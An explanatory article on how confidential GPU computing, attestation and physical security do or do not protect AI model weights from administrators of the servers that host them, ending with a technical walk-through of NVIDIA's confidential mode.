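# Keeping AI model weights hidden from host administrators with confidential GPU computing

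## What a host administrator can reach when a model runs on the host's machines

Confidential GPU computing is a set of hardware features that prevent a computer's administrators from reading the memory of a program running on it. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, and NVIDIA, the largest maker, has offered GPUs with these features since 2023. AI developers are interested in these features because they want to sell closed models, whose contents they keep secret, and some customers insist on running a model in their own buildings, on machines that their own staff control.

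The main thing a developer keeps secret is the model's weights, the learned numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that make up the model. When a bank runs the model on its own machines instead of getting answers over the internet, it holds the weights, and anyone there who copies them to another suitable machine can run the model without the developer.

Developers have begun supplying models to run on customers' premises. NVIDIA announced in May 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell PowerEdge XE9780 servers, and that SpaceXAI would follow with its own models. Dell's *PowerEdge XE9780* specification lists eight NVIDIA GPUs, two Intel processors and 32 memory module slots. According to Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control*, the product with Google comes fully managed, though the customer keeps control of network policies and security protocols. Suppose,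 as a harder case, that a bank buys such a server and administers it alone. Its system administrator has a badge that opens the server room and root access, meaning an account that the operating system does not restrict. The developer has a contract with the bank but no staff in the building.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported that an OpenAI representative had brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed security; van der Weij quotes the passage in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Armed security protects the weights in transit, but it does not limit what the laboratory's own administrators can read after installation.

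### From the disk to the GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) includes tests of a model with 397 billion weights on a server with eight B200 GPUs. At one byte per weight, the model takes up roughly 400 gigabytes. Dell lists 180 gigabytes of memory for each B200, so the model has to be spread over at least three GPUs.

The model's weights start out as files on the bank's server disk. If they are unprotected, the administrator can steal them by copying the files. The usual remedy is disk encryption, which a careful developer would combine with a virtual machine of its own. If only that virtual machine has the key to the encrypted disk, an administrator who copies the disk gets ciphertext. The hypervisor is the host's software that creates and controls virtual machines. If the model runs in one virtual machine and the bank's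 backup program runs in another, the hypervisor allocates memory to each and can pause either of them.

Disk encryption protects the weights only until the model starts. The virtual machine has to decrypt the files into CPU memory to load them, and on an ordinary server the hypervisor can read that memory. An administrator can save a snapshot of the virtual machine, a routine hypervisor function, and find the weights in it, probably along with the disk key. Network encryption protects the weights only on their way from the developer to the virtual machine, which then decrypts them. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights, among other data, are in plaintext in host memory and on the links between chips while a model runs. Anyone with enough privilege over the hypervisor or the host's operating system can read them there.

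The weights travel from CPU memory to the GPU over a link called PCIe. Software stages these transfers in buffers in host memory, and *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes how an attacker who controls the system software can read or alter them. Someone with tools who opens the server can also record the traffic on the link itself. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network without loss from PCIe traffic alone.

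Developers cannot avoid this exposure by keeping the weights encrypted throughout. Disks and network cards can handle encrypted weights because they only move data. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that a GPU has to compute with the weights, so they must end up in plaintext in its memory.

The weights also stay longest in GPU memory, because serving software loads them once at startup and leaves them there unchanged while the model answers what may be millions of requests. According to Volos and colleagues, the host of an unprotected server can address that memory directly over PCIe or map it into a program of its own. Jain and colleagues also cite TunnelS, an attack that used changes at the level of the driver (the software that operates the GPU) to copy GPU memory out during idle moments on the PCIe link, without interrupting the model.

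A raw copy of GPU memory has no labels showing which bytes belong to which layer of the model. But common serving software stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, and Jain and colleagues argue that this regularity is enough to work out the layers' boundaries and shapes. They propose a defence, a program that scrambles the layout, so they have some reason to emphasize the weakness. They also concede that an attacker who fully controls the host's operating system or hypervisor can defeat any defence of this type. The bank's administrator has that control, so software running on the host cannot reliably hide the weights from them.

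Because no single GPU holds the whole model, the GPUs also exchange data constantly over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. Most of this traffic is intermediate results, not weights. The greater danger to the weights is memory access over the link. Jain and colleagues warn that a GPU outside the deployment but on the same NVLink network may be able to read a neighbour's memory. The host's administrator decides which virtual machine gets which GPU. If the developer's virtual machine has all eight GPUs in the server, no outside GPU remains there to read their memory, and only the traffic on the links is still exposed.

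### Memory that the host cannot read

Chip makers have responded with the trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor designed so that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read or alter it. A payment program might keep its signing key in a TEE. The operating system can still start and stop the program, but copying the program's memory does not reveal the key.

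A confidential virtual machine extends this to a whole virtual machine. Intel sells the feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The CPU gives each such machine its own temporary key, encrypts data on the way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, so the hypervisor cannot read the machine's memory. If the bank's administrator copies that memory, the copy contains ciphertext.

That boundary ends at the CPU, however, and the weights have to leave it to reach the GPU. Hence the GPU needs a confidential mode: a setting in which it blocks the host's access and encrypts its traffic with the confidential virtual machine. (The weights in GPU memory stay in plaintext behind that barrier, as Jain and colleagues stress.)

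The developer also has to check remotely whether the bank has turned on these protections and left the software unchanged. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of what it is and what software it has loaded. The attestation lists a measurement of each component, which is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the component's contents. If an administrator changes one line of the firmware that starts the virtual machine, the hash changes, and the developer can refuse to send the key that decrypts the weights.

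CPUs had such protection long before GPUs did. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues of 51 designs for GPUs and other accelerators, traces the CPU versions back to Arm's TrustZone in 2004 and dates the formal study of accelerators to Graviton in 2018. In Graviton, Volos and colleagues moved direct control of GPU memory from the driver, which an attacker on the host may have corrupted, to a component inside the GPU that would block any request to map a protected program's memory to anyone else. No such GPU existed, so they emulated the hardware on ordinary NVIDIA cards and measured overheads of 17 to 33 percent, mostly from encrypting and decrypting traffic. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) objected that the proposals of those years neglected side channels, which are clues such as timing that leak even when the data itself stays hidden. They demonstrated an attack that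 used one.

Academic designers could not change NVIDIA's chips, so the first commercial version had to come from NVIDIA, with the H100 of its Hopper generation. NVIDIA opened a private preview in July 2023 and later a general release, which its *Confidential Compute* page dates to April 2024. That release covered a single GPU passed through to a virtual machine. Gu and colleagues tested H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a fifth of what the 400-gigabyte model needs. Their server had eight, but their platform supported only one in confidential mode.

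Blackwell, the next generation, is therefore the relevant one for the bank. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a confidential mode that spans up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypts the NVLink connections between them. VentureBeat reported that Vera Rubin, the successor NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs.

### Three kinds of insider

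A host administrator is any member of the host's staff with privileged control of its servers. Some administrators have more control than others, and Gu and colleagues assume an adversary who may have nearly full control. Splitting this adversary into three people is useful because a defence that stops one may do nothing against another.

The *software insider* has root access, controls the hypervisor and may work remotely. This person can take snapshots of virtual machines, read the transfer buffers in host memory and reassign GPUs. This access is enough to exploit nearly every point where the weights are exposed between the disk and the GPUs.

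The *firmware insider* can also change the code that runs beneath the operating system, such as the server's boot firmware or the GPU's start-up code. This insider also has access to the management controller, a small separate computer on the server's main board that staff can use to switch on, configure and update the server even when its operating system is down.

The *physical insider* can open the server and remove a GPU, tap the PCIe link, or fit a memory interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records or alters the traffic. Volos and colleagues trust the GPU package because a data-center GPU has its memory in the same package as the chip, while the wiring to CPU memory runs across the circuit board, where snooping is easy. Gu and colleagues also leave out attackers who cut into the package, because they consider it difficult and likely to destroy the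 silicon.

Large cloud companies can divide these powers among different employees, but in the bank's server room one employee may have all of them. If the bank's management wants the weights, it can assign whatever staff the job takes, and the bank also controls the building's locks, cameras and visitor log. A defence that stops only software attacks by insiders protects the developer from a curious or bribed employee, but much less from the bank itself. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* claims that confidential computing protects weights on infrastructure the model's owner does not control, even from administrators with full system privileges, but it does not discuss what happens when one of them opens the server.

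### The limits of the aim

Even if confidential GPU computing worked perfectly, it would only stop people from copying the weights or tampering with them. The bank's staff can still query the model, record its answers and train their own model to imitate it. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent this, because the answers must be readable for the product to be useful. A developer worried about imitation has to rely on other measures, such as a cap on queries or a contract clause against it.

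The guarantee does not cover availability either. Gu and colleagues point out that whoever controls the host can stop the service at any time. An administrator at the bank who shuts down the server should not obtain the weights by doing so, but the model stays offline until someone there restarts it.

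## Three views on whether hardware can keep weights from the host

People disagree about how well the hardware achieves even the narrow aim of preventing copying. NVIDIA and several security vendors claim that it is enough to let developers ship their weights into buildings they do not control. Some researchers who attack these chips reply that a host who can open the server can get around it. Others say the hardware reduces the number of staff who could steal the weights, but that locks, guards and procedures are needed to stop the rest.

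### The case for shipping the weights

NVIDIA argues that rules such as GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, tie a bank's sensitive records to its own premises, while developers have usually offered their most powerful models over the internet. Either the records or the models have to move, and NVIDIA concludes that "AI models must come to data." It claims that the same hardware can then protect the developer from the customer's staff and the customer from the developer.

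NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, from March 2026, describes the distrust among the model's developer, the host and the people whose data the model processes. The developer can't rely on the host's root administrator to leave the model alone. The host can't rely on the developer's software, which might contain malicious code or try to break out into the rest of the system. The data owners have reason to doubt both. NVIDIA's solution is a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key and releases it into protected memory only after a satisfactory attestation. NVIDIA writes that the host never gets the model in plaintext.

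This appeals to developers because they no longer have to know much about the host. An administrator with root access would still see only ciphertext, so developers do not need to ask whom the bank employs or how it screens them. They have to trust the chip makers instead, but there are only a few of those. Red Hat, which sells Linux and related software, argues that the protection is as useful in a company's own data center as in a public cloud, because company data centers also face the threat of a malicious insider with administrative access.

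Some vendors make stronger claims than NVIDIA. Corvex (2026) announced a product for running models on other companies' GPU servers, and its co-chief executive, Seth Demsey, said of it, "Protection is no longer a policy choice; it's a certainty." Corvex says the weights are in plaintext only in GPU memory and never enter the server's main memory. If so, an insider who taps the wiring to CPU memory will find no weights there, but may find other secrets. Corvex also describes GPU memory as hardware-encrypted, which conflicts with Jain and colleagues, who stress that the weights sit there in plaintext behind a barrier.

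Fortanix (2026), a company that sells attestation and key-management software, makes the claim for a harder setting. It says customers can run closed models on their own premises, or in air-gapped facilities, without putting the model owner's intellectual property at risk. In a survey Fortanix conducted with Atomik Research, 93 percent of AI leaders understood that traditional encryption does not protect data while a model is processing it, but only half could fully verify that such protection was in place. Fortanix benefits from this result because it sells such verification. Still, if the figure is roughly right, many organizations that have bought the hardware may not know whether it is protecting their data.

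The newest offer, NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, lets developers manage all the software on a server they rent or borrow from a cloud company or an enterprise. NVIDIA launched it on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a news report in Chinese. A bare-metal server has a single customer and runs without the host's hypervisor. Cohere, a developer of closed models, plans to build the option into its Model Vault service, and Dell, Cisco, HPE and Lenovo are to supply certified systems.

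NVIDIA says that with this option developers "operate and verify the environment themselves". In the bank's case, the developer's engineers would have the root account, while the bank would still control the building, the power supply and the staff with physical access. This improves protection against an insider attacking through software, who would lose the root account as well as the ability to read memory, but it does little to stop an employee who opens the server.

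NVIDIA's summary of the March article, which is labeled as AI-generated, lists three things its design does not cover: flaws in the application, attacks on availability, and the security of networks and storage outside the protected region. The list does not include physical attacks.

### The products offered as proof

NVIDIA's website presents two products as examples of weights protected on a customer's premises, one from Dell and SpaceXAI and the other from Deepgram and Fortanix. Google's Gemini on Dell servers is a third example.

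On the first, NVIDIA writes that Dell and SpaceXAI "use" confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights across the Dell AI Factory, Dell's line of AI servers and related products. In its May announcement, NVIDIA still described this as a plan for SpaceXAI's models. DataCentreNews UK reported that the two companies would offer SpaceXAI's Grok either entirely on premises or in a hybrid arrangement. The plan and the choice of hardware are therefore documented, but NVIDIA names no customer running Grok this way and describes no attempt to extract the weights.

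Deepgram sells speech models, and its product with Fortanix is for regulated industries that want to process recordings on their own machines. NVIDIA says the product keeps the weights and the audio "encrypted throughout active inference", meaning while the model is answering requests. This can't be literally true of the whole system because, as Gu and colleagues explained, a GPU has to compute with plaintext weights. It could be true if NVIDIA means that the weights are encrypted wherever the host's software can reach them. Fortanix names Deepgram among the companies that support its October announcement, which confirms a business relationship. NVIDIA describes the product in a single sentence and gives no measurements.

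There is more public information about Gemini. In 2025 NVIDIA quoted Sachin Gupta, a vice president at Google Cloud, on bringing Gemini on premises with Blackwell's "confidential computing capabilities". This was a promotional statement on NVIDIA's blog, which is weaker evidence than a technical document from Google would be. NVIDIA added that model owners could use the feature to protect their models against unauthorized access and tampering.

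Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* describes the same product as a private confidential computing environment with attestation and a secure BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. Dell says these features help customers meet rules on where their data is kept and who controls it. That benefits the bank, but it doesn't show how well Google's weights are protected from the bank. NVIDIA calls the model Gemini 3.0, while it is Gemini 3 Flash in the announcement that IT-Online carried. Flash is Google's label for its faster and cheaper models, so Google may be risking weights less valuable than its best ones.

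Neither NVIDIA's product page nor its May article cites an outside attempt to extract weights from any of the three products. The useful test for a developer would be to give a skilled team the same access as the bank, including root access and the server room key, and see whether it could extract the weights.

Published checks can fall well short of this. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a standard from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, that lets developers set the conditions under which a customer's machine receives the decryption key. OPAQUE's public suite of 91 tests checks the protocol's logic on synthetic evidence but does not cryptographically verify the GPU, so anyone can pass all 91 on an ordinary computer with no protection.

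OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100, and AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence that approved machines can get the key, but they provide little evidence about whether a hostile host can get it too.

### The case that physical access defeats it

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues argue that many people use TEEs for a purpose the chip makers never intended. They write that server TEEs are designed for data centers and "rely on the operator for physical security", yet many applications use them with the "explicit goal of avoiding operator trust". A TEE that depends on the operator to guard the machine cannot also protect the machine's contents from that operator.

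Their examples come mainly from cryptocurrency networks, which often let anyone join with a machine in any location if it presents an acceptable attestation. One example is BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum system that uses Intel TDX to keep its operators honest and processes millions of dollars each month. Chuang and colleagues showed how a malicious operator could extract its secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without detection.

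The bank resembles that operator in the ways that matter most. It has the machine in its own building, may want the weights, and can take its time. The main difference is that the developer knows who the bank is and has a contract with it. An anonymous operator has little to fear from a court, but the bank could face a ruinous lawsuit if the developer found out that it had stolen the weights.

Chuang and colleagues recorded memory traffic for under $1,000 and extracted an attestation key, the private key that hardware uses to sign its attestations, from a fully updated Intel machine. Earlier research had put the cost of recording memory traffic at about $170,000, and people who rely on TEEs have often argued that physical attacks need a laboratory and expensive equipment.

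With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one. This weakens Corvex's point that the weights never enter main memory, because the attacker doesn't need to read them there if a forged attestation gets the key broker to send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running their programs outside any TEE.

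Neither CPU maker disputes the result. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but states that this "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, says that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

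When a manufacturer calls an attack out of scope, it means that the company never promised to stop the attack and will not treat a successful one as a defect to repair. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in current processors through an update. A server with one of those processors will therefore keep the weakness for as long as the processor stays in use.

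These exclusions also limit what NVIDIA can promise. When a developer checks a confidential virtual machine with a Blackwell GPU, NVIDIA's attestation service examines the GPU's report together with measurements from Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The GPU's protection thus depends on a CPU whose maker gives no guarantee against the bank's physical insider. NVIDIA attaches no such reservation when it tells developers that their weights are safe on infrastructure they do not own. (Neither statement covers machines built around NVIDIA's own CPUs, such as the Vera Rubin rack. The Dell server in the bank has Intel processors.)

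To the extent that the experiments hold up, this seems to be a decisive objection to the broad claim that the hardware alone protects a developer's weights from everyone at the bank. It is a weaker objection to using the hardware at all. Chuang and colleagues tell users to make sure they trust their cloud provider, but do not recommend abandoning TEEs.

### The case for one layer among several

Chuang and colleagues discuss remedies that already combine hardware with physical security for the building. They report that, since their disclosure, some deployments have adopted location checks, which let users confirm that a machine is in a secure cloud facility. A stricter version keeps a list of individual processors known to be in physically secure places and releases secrets only to those.

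Suppose a cloud company has 500 employees who could get root access to its servers, and 20 of them may also enter the server room. If confidential mode stops every software attack, the 480 who can't enter the room are no longer a danger. The company can then put cameras on the other 20 and forbid any of them to enter alone, which it could hardly do with 500 people working remotely.

The benefit is smaller at the bank. If one employee has both the root account and a badge for the server room, confidential mode makes stealing the weights harder for that person but doesn't reduce the number of insiders who could do it. Location checks also help less, because proof that the server is in the bank's data center reassures the bank's clients, while the developer is worried about the people who work there. Someone independent of the bank would have to control or at least inspect the room, but the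 bank bought the server partly to keep outsiders away from its data.

Some hosts have started to sell a layered design. CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, announced a framework in October 2026 with six parts:

- encryption keys that the customer holds
- customer approval before CoreWeave's staff get access to a machine
- attestation of the infrastructure
- NVIDIA's confidential computing
- a commitment not to train CoreWeave's own models on customers' data or weights
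- encryption of traffic on its network

CoreWeave has not yet started the fourth part, which it plans to introduce first on selected bare-metal servers. CoreWeave claims that the six parts together "minimize" its role in the customer's chain of trust, which is more modest than the certainty Demsey expressed. Chen Goldberg, an executive vice president, says that security can't rest on a provider's promises about its own behavior, but the fifth part is such a promise. None of the six parts covers who may enter the server room, which Intel and AMD leave to the host in their statements.

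A developer can't safely assume that hosts are good at this. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds* quotes Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, on his talks with "neoclouds", the newer companies that rent out AI chips. He said some of the leading ones "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms or physical datacenter security practices", and he had found only one with strong enough safeguards to consider using for customers. Wendell is just one buyer commenting on social media, and he didn't name the companies he criticized. But running GPU servers is these companies' main business, and a bank has less practice at it.

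The same concern comes up in policy, where the hosts may be in other countries. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, discusses the American plan to export complete AI systems, with US cloud firms operating data centers in partner countries. Local employees, data center operators and foreign governments could all threaten the weights there. Because every site has the same weights, a thief needs to succeed only once, so the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center in the network. This is also an argument for fewer sites, and so against the wide distribution that NVIDIA is promoting.

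OPAQUE's caution is significant because the company has a commercial reason to claim more. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, advertises the standard as one that "protects the model from the customer". But no one can tell from a valid signature whether the signing key is still in the hardware or an attacker has extracted it. Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE refers users to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved this problem. Even NVIDIA, answering a question about regulatory compliance, says that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself" and advises customers to review their full architecture.

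This position is the hardest of the three to refute, partly because it is the most modest. It becomes useful to a developer only when someone specifies which physical controls would be enough in a building the customer owns, who would operate them, and how the developer would find out if the controls failed.

### The questions that divide them

The three views disagree least about software isolation. Chuang and colleagues accept that TEEs are built to withstand attackers who have root access and can change any of the system's software. Their criticism is about attackers with physical access. The other two positions depend on software isolation. If an administrator could extract the weights remotely through a flaw in the GPU's firmware or the virtual machine's software, NVIDIA's claim would fail without anyone opening a server. The layered approach would also be weaker, because all 500 of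 the cloud company's administrators would again be a threat to the weights.

Releasing keys without outside contact is harder, and Fortanix has made the boldest claim about it. Under OPAQUE's standard, the key broker checks whether any certificate has been revoked, and the developer can withdraw access later if conditions change. Both depend on current information. In an air-gapped facility, the broker would probably have to run inside the host's building, using revocation data that someone carried in by hand, and the developer could not send it new instructions. Whether the developer can still rely on the broker's decision is a separate problem from whether the GPU protects the weights.

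The three views differ most on physical access. The equipment for a physical attack costs under $1,000, so any organization that can afford a server with eight Blackwell GPUs can afford it. A host may still be deterred by the skill and time an attack takes, the risk of damaging the machine, and the chance that the developer notices. Whether the hardware can keep the weights from the host also depends on who guards the server room.

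Whether confidential mode is worth using depends partly on its drawbacks. NVIDIA claims that a model can run in this mode at up to 98 percent of its unprotected speed. If the slowdown is that small, a developer has good reason to insist on confidential mode even if it stops only insiders who attack through software. The bank, however, has to run software that its own security staff cannot inspect. NVIDIA includes this worry in its account of mutual mistrust, and a bank that must answer to regulators for everything on its network may care about it more than about speed.

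## How a GPU in confidential mode shuts out the host's software

All three views largely accept the software isolation, which depends on a few small processors and a set of hardware firewalls inside the GPU. The GPU has to accept weights and commands from the developer's virtual machine while blocking the bank's administrator, even though both reach it over the same PCIe link.

NVIDIA publishes overviews of the design but keeps most of the firmware and the register specifications secret. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out much of the rest by adding logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from its closed-source software and comparing the results with the company's patents. They tested H100s, and the bank's B200s are a generation newer, so some details may differ.

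### Starting from signed firmware

Every GPU runs firmware, the low-level code that controls its hardware. An administrator who could replace the firmware with a version that copies out memory would not need to break any encryption. Secure boot prevents this by making each piece of code check the digital signature on the next piece before starting it. No earlier code can check the first piece, called the root of trust, so the manufacturer fixes it permanently in the chip.

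According to its July 2023 whitepaper on the H100, NVIDIA built up the protections behind confidential mode over several GPU generations, starting with the V100, which authenticated its start-up firmware. The T4 also encrypted that firmware so that attackers could not easily search it for flaws, and the Ampere generation added a separate controller to check whether the firmware was still valid.

On an H100 the chain of checks runs from that separate controller, if the board has one, through three processors:

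- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Both the separate controller and permanent code inside the FSP check its firmware. The FSP then verifies the code that starts the GSP.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources and carries out requests from the driver. In confidential mode it also negotiates the encryption keys.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up the protected part of GPU memory, signs the attestation report, verifies or decrypts data from the virtual machine, and erases memory that programs have finished with.

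The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so on its way to the GPU it passes through memory that the administrator can change. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver puts two firmware images there and sends the FSP the address and signature of the first. The FSP copies the image and then verifies the signature. Copying first should stop an administrator from swapping the image between the check and the start. The verified code then copies in the second image, checks it too, and starts the GSP. If an administrator tampers with either image, the GPU should fail to start, which interrupts service but doesn't expose the weights.

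A valid signature proves that NVIDIA issued the firmware, but the firmware may still have flaws. A firmware insider might try to install an older signed version with a known weakness. NVIDIA lists such rollbacks among the attacks that confidential mode covers, and the GPU's attestation report shows the developer which version is running. The developer also has to trust NVIDIA to guard its signing keys, because anyone with those keys could sign firmware that the GPU would accept.

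Outsiders do not know exactly how the processors divide the work. Gu and colleagues interpret *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), to mean that the FSP sets up confidential mode and attestation. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing this instead. Gu and colleagues also found signs in the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. They conclude that the division of work makes no difference to security, since the developer has to trust both processors anyway.

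### The host controls the switch

The bank, not the developer, turns on confidential mode. The hypervisor or the server's management controller writes the setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and it takes effect at the next reset. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the GPU's firmware then erases the memory and internal state, including any old keys, and configures the firewalls before it enables the PCIe link.

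This order protects the weights if an administrator turns the mode off while the model is running. The mode stays on until the GPU resets, and the reset erases the weights before the host can read the memory that held them. If the developer's virtual machine shuts down, the GPU stays locked until a reset. NVIDIA designed the lock to guard against cold boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine to read what is left in its memory.

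An administrator could leave the mode off, or choose a third setting that NVIDIA provides for developers' tools. NVIDIA's descriptions of this setting conflict. Its H100 whitepaper says that the GPU keeps its full protections except on the data paths the tools need, while Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides say that the protections are off and only the driver behaves as if they were on, so a developer should treat the setting as unprotected. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its August release notes that a GPU in this setting accepts work without waiting for anyone to approve it, but that attestation fails. The developer can therefore guard against a wrong setting by withholding the decryption key until the GPU has proved which mode it is in.

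### Agreeing on keys over a hostile link

The driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GPU need to establish a shared secret over a link that the administrator can watch. They do this with SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that devices use to identify themselves and set up encrypted sessions. The driver opens the session and the GSP responds.

The secret comes from a Diffie-Hellman exchange, shown here with tiny numbers. The driver and the GPU publicly agree on 23 and 5. The driver secretly picks 7, divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The GPU secretly picks 3, divides 5³ by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The driver then divides 10⁷ by 23, and the GPU divides 17³ by 23. Both get a remainder of 14, which is now their shared secret. The administrator has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10, but neither of the secret choices. With numbers this small, anyone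 could try every possibility in seconds. At the sizes used in practice, no known method would let an ordinary computer find the secret in a useful time.

Instead of only watching the link, an administrator who controls it can answer in the GPU's place and run a separate exchange with each side. To prevent this, the driver must verify that it is communicating with a real GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses in each H100 and says it destroys every other copy of the private part during manufacturing. The GPU's attestation report depends on that key.

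The driver and the GPU derive the session keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues count 44 of them on an H100. Most belong to copy engines, the units that move data in and out of GPU memory. The H100 has eight logical copy engines for secure transfers. Each has one pair of keys for the operating system's drivers and another for ordinary applications, and each pair has one key for data going to the GPU and one for data coming back. The eight engines therefore have 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 keys.

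The GSP has six more keys. Two protect the commands and replies it exchanges with the driver, two protect memory transfers, and two protect reports of memory faults. SEC2 has the last six, three for encrypting data and three for signing it. Separate keys limit what an administrator can do by rerouting messages. A copy engine that receives a message encrypted for another copy engine has the wrong key and rejects it.

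These keys are temporary, and the hypervisor cannot read where the hardware stores them. If the driver exits, the keys are lost, and the GPU will not start a new session until a reset has erased its memory. NVIDIA therefore tells users to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded. After each GPU restart at the bank, only the encrypted files on the disk remain. The developer's virtual machine has to decrypt the weights and send them to the GPU again, so it must obtain the decryption key again unless it has kept a copy in its own protected memory.

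### One block of weights on its way to the GPU

Suppose the virtual machine has obtained the decryption key and has just decrypted the first half-megabyte of the model. The block is in the virtual machine's private memory. The hypervisor cannot read it there, but neither can the GPU, because the CPU keeps all devices out of private memory by default. The block has to leave that memory to reach the GPU, and it does so in four steps:

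1. Driver software in the virtual machine encrypts the block with AES-GCM, a standard method that hides data and also produces a short tag for detecting changes. It uses one copy engine's key for data going to the GPU.
2. The driver writes the result to a staging buffer, an area of CPU memory that the virtual machine shares with the host. (NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer.)
3. The copy engine fetches the block over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the block inside the GPU.
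4. The plaintext goes into the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that the firewalls guard.

The CPU does not encrypt the staging buffer with the virtual machine's memory key, so anyone who controls the host can read it. But the driver has already encrypted the contents with the session key, so an administrator who copies the entire 400-gigabyte model as it passes through the buffer gets only ciphertext.

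The evidence for this path is good but partly indirect. The component that sends weights to the GPU is part of CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for running programs on its GPUs. Gu and colleagues saw this component collect the copy engines' keys and call a standard encryption library, but they could not follow the weights through the component. They label their account of the rest "reasoned speculation", though it matches NVIDIA's description.

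A later measurement also supports it. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU to the CPU and counted the calls to the decryption function. The 17,505 calls handled 8.44 gibibytes in pieces of about 517 kilobytes, the size of the staging buffer. So nearly all the data, and probably all of it, was encrypted in transit. If transfers to the GPU use pieces of the same size, the 400-gigabyte model crosses the link in about 770,000 pieces.

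### What the protected region allows

The protected region takes up most of the GPU's memory. The small remainder holds data that others must be able to access, such as encrypted commands. One firewall blocks the host from reaching the protected region over PCIe, and another blocks other GPUs from reaching it over NVLink.

The GPU also restricts its own components. The compute engines, which do the model's arithmetic, can no longer use unprotected memory once they have accessed the protected region. The hardware blocks any attempt and reports a fault. Copy engines may move data out of the region, but they encrypt it first. A faulty program on the GPU therefore should not be able to write plaintext weights into memory the host can read.

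Commands also need protection, because an attacker who could insert them might make the GPU do something the developer didn't request. On an ordinary server, the driver leaves lists of commands in memory that the CPU and GPU share. Gu and colleagues traced what replaces these shared lists in one of the open-source drivers. At startup, the driver sends SEC2 a fixed set of signed commands, which SEC2 verifies before running. These commands set up 16 launch channels whose command lists are inside the protected region. Each channel then alternates between decrypting a batch of commands into protected memory and running that batch.

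The older software was not designed to withstand a hostile host, so NVIDIA has had to adapt each data path separately. Some of the commands' bookkeeping data is still unprotected in shared memory.

Memory that a program frees must also be erased, or the next program might find weights in it. The driver splits this memory into chunks and signs an erase command for each one. SEC2 checks the signature and overwrites the chunk with zeros, so an administrator who alters a command in transit cannot make the GPU erase a different area.

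### Altered and replayed messages

An administrator who cannot read the traffic can still tamper with it, most simply by changing some of the ciphertext in the staging buffer. AES-GCM detects this because the receiver recomputes the authentication tag with its own copy of the key, and the result does not match the tag sent with the message. The administrator cannot compute a matching tag without the key.

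A replay attack is harder to catch because the administrator records a genuine message, including its tag, and sends it again. The defence is a number called the initialization vector (IV), which changes with every message. AES-GCM uses the key and the IV to generate a stream of random-looking bits and combines it with the plaintext, so the same plaintext gives a different ciphertext each time.

Each end takes the IV from its own counter, which it advances after every message, rather than from the message itself. Suppose the administrator records message 41 and sends it again when message 60 is due. The GPU tries to decrypt it with the 60th IV, the tag doesn't match, and the transfer fails. Messages that arrive out of order fail the same check, as does the next message after a missing one.

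The two ends must never use an IV twice with the same key. If they did, both messages would be encrypted with the same stream *S*, giving the ciphertexts *C*₁ = *P*₁ ⊕ *S* and *C*₂ = *P*₂ ⊕ *S*, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels *S* and leaves *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂. Anyone who knew or could guess a block of one plaintext could then compute the matching block of the other.

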